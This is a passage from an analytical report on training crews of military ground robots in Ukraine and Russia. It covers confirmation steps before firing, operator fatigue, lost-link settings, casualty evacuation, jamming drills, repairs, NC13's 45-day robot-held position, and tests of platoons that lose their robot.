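This remedy requires no extra soldiers, and for most units it would be the best place to start. But the screen can show only what the software has detected. If the robot has failed to detect a trench, the planned path will run across it, and a neat line on a map may make the operator more confident than the camera picture alone would.

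### Required confirmations

An army can also make the robot stop and wait for approval. This helps most before a weapon fires, because that decision is rare and can't be undone. It works badly as a general precaution. If a carrier asked for approval every 200 metres on a 20-kilometre route, the operator would have to answer 100 times. At 15 seconds each, the halts would add 25 minutes to an 80-minute trip and leave the carrier standing in the open. If only one request in 100 mattered, the operator would probably be pressing "yes" from habit by the time it came.

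Some threats also arrive too fast for human confirmation. For incoming missiles, Barnes and colleagues describe a compromise in which an operator can override the defence until a set moment, after which the system acts by itself. Midwood notes that a system that always waits for a lengthy confirmation may be of little value in an emergency. Letting a system act without confirmation is defensible if people set the limits in advance and the screen clearly shows which mode is active. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" did not know which mode was active.

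A confirmation step is most useful when it makes the operator form his own opinion. He could look at the unmarked camera picture and record what he sees before the screen shows the software's label. If his answer differs from the label, he would have to look again or ask another observer before firing. Nobody appears to have tested this on armed ground robots. It would add several seconds to each decision, so it suits a robot watching a distant tree line better than one at a doorway.

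### Shorter shifts

People soon get worse at watching for rare events. In experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Operators watch a more varied picture than a dial, so they may stay alert for longer, but a unit should check whether they are still alert well before the end of an 80-minute supply run.

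Two operators could take turns of 20 to 30 minutes. The one off duty could watch for drones, so the other could keep looking at the screen. But each change of operator is itself a takeover, and the new operator starts with a poor picture of the situation. The pair should therefore switch while the robot is halted under cover, and the outgoing operator should point out the next difficult stretch before handing over the controls. A crew with only one trained operator can't do this, so its commander can only slow the robot, shorten the route or have a second soldier taught to drive it.

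## Training for jamming, breakdown and the loss of the robot

A crew can lose its robot even when its members take turns at the screen and never look away. Jamming can cut the radio link, mud can cover the camera, or the battery can run out before the robot reaches the pick-up point. These failures are not the operator's fault, and watching more closely would not prevent them.

Crews in Ukraine routinely lose ground robots. On active parts of the front a robot usually lasts only three or four missions, InternetUA reports, so a crew that makes one trip a day can expect to lose about two a week. Experienced crews therefore get plenty of practice at dealing with a lost robot, but new operators and the riflemen waiting for the robot do not.

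### Stop, return or continue

*Lost-link behaviour* is what a robot does when contact with its operator breaks. Someone has to choose it before departure, because nobody can send the robot instructions once contact is lost.

| Setting | What the robot does | What the operator can still rely on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts where it is | Knowing where it is | It becomes a still target |
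| Return | Drives back along its recorded path | Predicting its route | It leaves the people who were waiting for it |
| Continue | Carries on with the task | Predicting its route, if the software works | Nobody can stop it |

The simplest setting for a robot that loses its link is to stop. Militarnyi's *Ukraine's Armed Forces Receive Kaban Remote-Control System for Off-Road Vehicles* (2026) describes a kit that turns an ordinary vehicle into a ground robot and brings it to an emergency stop if communications fail. The operator then knows to within a few metres where the vehicle is, and it will not run anyone over, but he cannot move it out of sight of a drone.

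A robot that turns back along its route after losing contact has a good chance of regaining it, because the link worked on the ground it has just crossed. But it has to track its position and steer itself, which is hard if the enemy is also jamming satellite navigation. It may also meet another vehicle that was following it.

A robot that keeps driving after it loses contact can continue its mission, but its operator cannot stop it if soldiers move onto its route. At 3 metres per second, it could be anywhere along the next 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes.

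Few robots can continue for long without a link to their operator. If the link had been down, the Lava regiment's robot would have been stuck at the wall of vegetation where its operator took over.

The case for letting a robot continue on its own is strongest on very long trips, because no crew can watch a screen well all day. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reports such a trip with equipment made by Tencore, which calls the trip the first of its kind in the world. In an interview published three weeks earlier, the company had said that a mission in the summer was "maybe" the first. The evidence so far comes from the manufacturer and does not show how the robots would cope with a long break in contact.

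A time limit makes it safer to let a robot keep driving after it loses contact. Suppose the operator knows that a hill blocks the radio for 200 metres, which the robot crosses in about 67 seconds. He could set it to drive on for 90 seconds and then stop if contact has not returned. It would travel at most 270 metres without supervision, over ground he has already examined. An armed robot needs a separate setting for the gun, which should be unable to fire without a live link even when the vehicle is allowed to keep driving.

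### Planning a casualty evacuation

Suppose a robot with an armoured capsule is sent to fetch a soldier with a leg wound 12 kilometres from the launch point. "Return" is a sensible setting on the way out, when the capsule is empty, but it could be disastrous on the way home. If the software makes the robot retrace its latest movements, it will carry the casualty back towards the front, whereas if "return" means driving to the launch point, it will take him home. The operator has to find out which meaning applies while the robot is empty, and someone has to check the setting again once the casualty is on board.

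For the journey home, the operator might set the robot to continue over open stretches it crossed safely an hour earlier and to stop elsewhere. The casualty would then be the only person near enough to halt it. A stop switch inside the capsule would help, provided the soldiers who load him show him where it is.

The operator also needs a battery limit, which is much easier to set before the mission than while a wounded man's friends are on the radio. If a full charge lasts 36 kilometres on this ground, the robot should reach the casualty with about 67 per cent left. Driving home takes 33 per cent, and adding half of that as a reserve makes the limit 50 per cent. If less than that remains on arrival, the crew should use a nearer handover point or send another vehicle to meet the robot.

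Soldiers at the position need a plan in case the robot doesn't come. Online.UA's *Operation "Tvis". NRK helped medics save the life of a Ukrainian fighter* describes an evacuation that succeeded on the eleventh attempt. In another case, a robot brought a soldier out 33 days after he was wounded, according to dev.ua's *MAUL IRC with armored capsule successfully evacuated wounded Ukrainian soldier* (2025). These are extreme cases that units publicised because they ended well. Still, riflemen who have learned only to stop the bleeding and wait for the robot may have to care for a wounded soldier for weeks.

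The hardest decision is what to do if the robot stops with the casualty inside. Before departure, the commander should settle how long to wait and whom or what to send next, such as a second robot after 15 minutes or soldiers from the nearest position after dark. The operator will be too busy trying to restore the link to weigh one life against several others. A school could rehearse this by loading a mannequin, as the crews at the Lviv contest did, and having an instructor cut the link just afterwards.

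### Drills for jamming and a lost picture

Zvezda's *Операторов наземных роботов под Владимиром научили работать в условиях РЭБ* (2026), an August report by the Russian defence ministry's television channel, follows an army course that trains ground robot operators to work under jamming. The soldiers, based in the Vladimir region, east of Moscow, start with theory, including how radio waves bend around obstacles and where hills and buildings block the signal. They also learn to maintain the engine and electronics.

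On the range, operators drive through water, woodland, rubble and mock city streets while jamming equipment weakens the link to the robot and its video. If the video disappears completely, the operator has to keep moving, steering by the picture from a small aerial drone. His crew commander uses a drone to follow the route, talks him through difficult stretches and warns him of approaching attack drones. If one comes, they try to hide the robot in bushes.

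This drill prepares operators well for a broken camera but less well for jamming, because the aerial drone replaces only the picture. An operator whose commands are not getting through can see that his robot is stuck in a ditch but cannot drive it out. The drone also needs a pilot and its own radio link, which the same jammer may cut. If each drone can stay up for 20 minutes, an 80-minute supply run needs four flights.

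An instructor told Zvezda that nobody in the current intake had received an unsatisfactory grade. This could mean that the teaching is excellent or that the course is easy to pass, and Zvezda, as the ministry's own channel, has little reason to broadcast a high failure rate. Its report is therefore better evidence of what the army teaches than of how well operators learn it.

Ukrainian instructors also use aerial drones to carry the link to the robot. In *Viktor Pavlov* (2025), an interview with the news site Censor.net, the founder of the 3rd Assault Brigade's school explains that a drone can give the operator a view from above or relay a backup channel. He says an operator with a stable digital link can rely on the robot's forward camera. His trainees practise in a simulator where one person drives the robot and another flies the drone. If they fail to hide the robot, an attack drone can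 destroy it.

Kaban uses Starlink as its main link and can also use radio control with analogue video. A spare link helps most if it fails for different reasons from the main one. Suppose the satellite link fails on one trip in ten and the radio on one in five. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail on one trip in 50. But a deep, wooded ravine can block both links, and a flat battery cuts off both. A relay drone overhead avoids some of these shared causes, so it may be a better spare than another antenna on the same vehicle.

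The shortage of good links limits whole armies as well as crews. Chebotarov (2026), in *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series*, interviewed Vladyslav Urubkov of Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian foundation that supports the armed forces. The interview's takeaways list connectivity as the biggest constraint on ground robots and warn against depending on one provider. Training can't protect a unit from its satellite provider switching off the service, but practice on the radio link would keep some robots moving.

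Instructors should vary the communications fault between runs. They could cut only the video in one run, only the commands in another, and both in a third. An operator who has lost the picture but can still send commands should stop the robot immediately. One who can see but not steer should let go of the controls, so that the robot doesn't lurch when contact returns, and ask for the relay drone. Instructors can score each run by how long the operator takes to identify the fault. Outages also lower trust in a robot, so it is better for operators to have their first one on the range.

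### Flat batteries, mud and repairs

In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), the spokesman for Ukraine's Third Army Corps said there is never enough battery charge. His remedies were bigger batteries or two to four batteries per robot. Ukrainian officials also called it a misconception that any aerial drone pilot can sit down and run a ground-robot mission, because there are far more obstacles on the ground.

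Sometimes the operator can do nothing about these obstacles. In *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*, Mukhina (2026) describes how two passing cyclists pulled a robot out with a rope. A month earlier, another local resident had cleared an obstacle from a robot's path, according to NV's *Ukrainian civilian risks life to clear path for frontline ground robotic drone* (2026). Both robots got moving again, but an army cannot rely on civilians to risk their lives for a vehicle meant to keep soldiers out of danger. Crews could instead practise towing one robot with another and agree beforehand when to abandon a stuck robot.

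Both armies train operators to repair their robots. On the Russian course, crews check the robot after every run so that they can fix faults themselves in the field. Pavlov's trainees service theirs before and after each run, and learn to change wheels and tighten tracks. Pavlov told Koval (2026), in *UGVs Are Basically Glovo at War*, that his school had trained 257 soldiers on its advanced course in a year. He also said that every combat unit needs a workshop with radio technicians and network engineers as well as mechanics, and that nobody in Ukraine was training such engineers systematically.

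Units have begun to fill the gap themselves. ArmyInform's *Masters of ground drones* (2026) reports that the workshops of the 93rd Mechanised Brigade's ground-robot battalion now serve dozens of units in the Donetsk region. Some come to train from scratch, some come straight from a training centre, and others bring robots that need setting up or repairing. Soldiers still need lessons after a training centre, which suggests that the centres leave out something the front requires.

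About a dozen soldiers assemble and repair robots every day at a Khartia brigade workshop. One of them says in *Inside a Secret Workshop Near Kharkiv, Ukrainian Soldiers Build Robots* that about 90 per cent of a robot's components survive a hit that stops it, and that some robots return to service the same day. But the workshop receives only robots that are recovered, so the figure is probably too high for all robots that are hit.

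New robots often arrive too late to replace the losses. The commander of the strike unit NC13 told Liuksikov (*The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, 2025) that a robot usually took four to eight months to get from the manufacturer through the state's warehouses to a combat unit, while needs at the front changed every two months. If each robot lasts three or four missions, a unit without a workshop or private donors would soon run out of robots.

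### NC13 and the 45-day position

NC13 has the best-known combat record of any ground-robot unit. Its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи не кровоточать* (2026) that his command staff are all former infantrymen who know where a robot is and isn't useful. The unit runs its own course of about six weeks and has trained soldiers from other brigades on it. Zinkevych told Liuksikov that training a machine gunner is hard, and that training one to work remotely through a turret's software is harder.

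In its most famous mission, one tracked robot with a heavy machine gun took the place of infantry at a contested crossroads for 45 days. The operator was about 10 kilometres away, according to Washington Technology. Other accounts mention a shelter four kilometres back, which may have been where the service crew worked. Aerial drones watched for Russian soldiers, and once a threat was confirmed, the operator received a signal and opened fire. The head of the robot's manufacturer said in 24 Kanal's *Сам проти російської піхоти* (2026) that the gun mainly forced attackers to lie down, and grenade launchers or attack drones then finished them off.

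Every two days the robot drove back to the service crew. Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off Russians* reports that the crew took about four hours to service the gun, reload it and recharge the battery. The unit later bought spare battery packs with its own money and cut the stop to two hours. One stop every two days makes about 22 stops over 45 days, so the robot was out of action for between 44 and 88 hours, plus driving time. Zinkevych says no soldiers were at the position, so other weapons presumably had to cover it during those hours.

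The accounts differ on how continuous the defence was. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, the robot withdrew to cover every evening, which would mean it was away much of the time. Business Insider reports that it served at several positions, wherever observation posts requested it. The manufacturer dates the mission to summer 2024, but Zinkevych told Tucha that his unit switched to strike missions only in summer 2025, so the later date is more likely. All these accounts rely on the unit, its corps or the manufacturer. "Held a position for 45 days" is best read as 45 days of regular duty in one sector.

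Supervision was probably weakest in bad weather. The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva reports that the robot was especially useful in fog, rain and snow, when Russian groups tried to slip through because drones could not see them. The operator also lost the drones' view then, and had to rely on little besides the robot's own camera when deciding whether to fire.

Nasha Niva adds that the Russians never realised they were fighting a machine and never hit it. If so, they had no reason to jam it on purpose. The mission is good evidence that a crew can keep one robot supplied and working for six weeks, but weak evidence that an operator would stay in control against an enemy who knows about the robot. The unit also never had to cope with the robot being destroyed.

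NC13's totals come from the unit itself. Tucha reports more than 60 assault and special operations, 103 sabotage missions in the enemy's rear and over 400 strikes in nine months. RBC-Ukraine reports 419 successful missions, all deep in the enemy's rear, which does not fit Tucha's figure of 103. Neither gives the number of failures, so outsiders cannot work out how often jamming or a breakdown ended a mission.

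The unit's claim of 6,000 lives saved calls for even more caution. Zinkevych explains that the figure counts soldiers whom robots replaced, but most of them would presumably have survived. His example is a dugout that would take up to eight people to destroy. Even if robots had replaced eight people on each of the 419 missions, the total would be about 3,350.

### Training with and without the robot

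De Boisboissel advises training both with robots and without them. The more a unit uses its robots, the more it needs the training without them. RBC-Ukraine reports that ground robots carried out 90 per cent of difficult evacuations in the Third Army Corps' autumn 2026 offensive. If that is right, few of the corps' newer riflemen will have carried a casualty far by hand, which they will have to do when the robots fail.

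A company can start by doing one exercise in four without robots. Soldiers would carry the stretcher and the water themselves, and find their own way. But knowing from the start that they had no robot, they would pack lighter and choose an easier route. Losing the robot halfway is harder. If a squad of nine has 250 kilograms on a robot that stops, each soldier would have to take on another 28 kilograms to carry it all, so the squad leader has to choose quickly what to leave behind.

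An army can test this by extending the drill in which an instructor stops the robot without warning. Platoons supply a position three kilometres away and bring back a casualty. In some randomly chosen runs, the robot stays off for the rest of the run. An umpire records how long the platoon takes to deliver the casualty and counts its errors, such as ammunition left on the robot, wrong turns, missed radio reports and soldiers bunching in the open.

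Those results mean little without a comparison. A platoon that has never had a robot should do the same task, starting where the other platoon's robot stopped and with the same load and casualty. Otherwise the platoon with the robot benefits from the distance the robot has already covered. A platoon that normally has a robot but learns that morning that it will not get one is also a useful comparison. The times below are invented.

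| Platoon's experience | On the day | Time to deliver the casualty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a robot | Loses it without warning | 70 minutes |
| Trained with a robot | Knows from the start that it has none | 60 minutes |
| Never had a robot | Has none | 50 minutes |

Here, dependence on the robot adds 20 minutes. Half of that comes from surprise, which the platoon could reduce by rehearsing who takes which load when the robot stops. The other 10 minutes suggest that its soldiers have become worse at carrying, navigating or working as a team without the robot. Rehearsing the handover would not fix that, so they also need more days on foot.

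One run per platoon would not be reliable evidence, because some platoons are fitter or better led. If times typically vary by about 15 minutes either way, an army would need roughly nine platoons in each group to detect a 20-minute gap reliably. It should also test some platoons whose robots keep working, because a unit that is 20 minutes slower after losing its robot may still be better off overall if the robot saves an hour on most days.

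None of the armies discussed here appears to have published such a comparison. Ukrainian units track how many missions their robots complete, how many robots come back and how long repairs take, according to Chebotarov. Those figures don't measure how well the soldiers manage without the robots. An army that wants to find out should run the test soon, while it still has platoons that have never worked with a robot.
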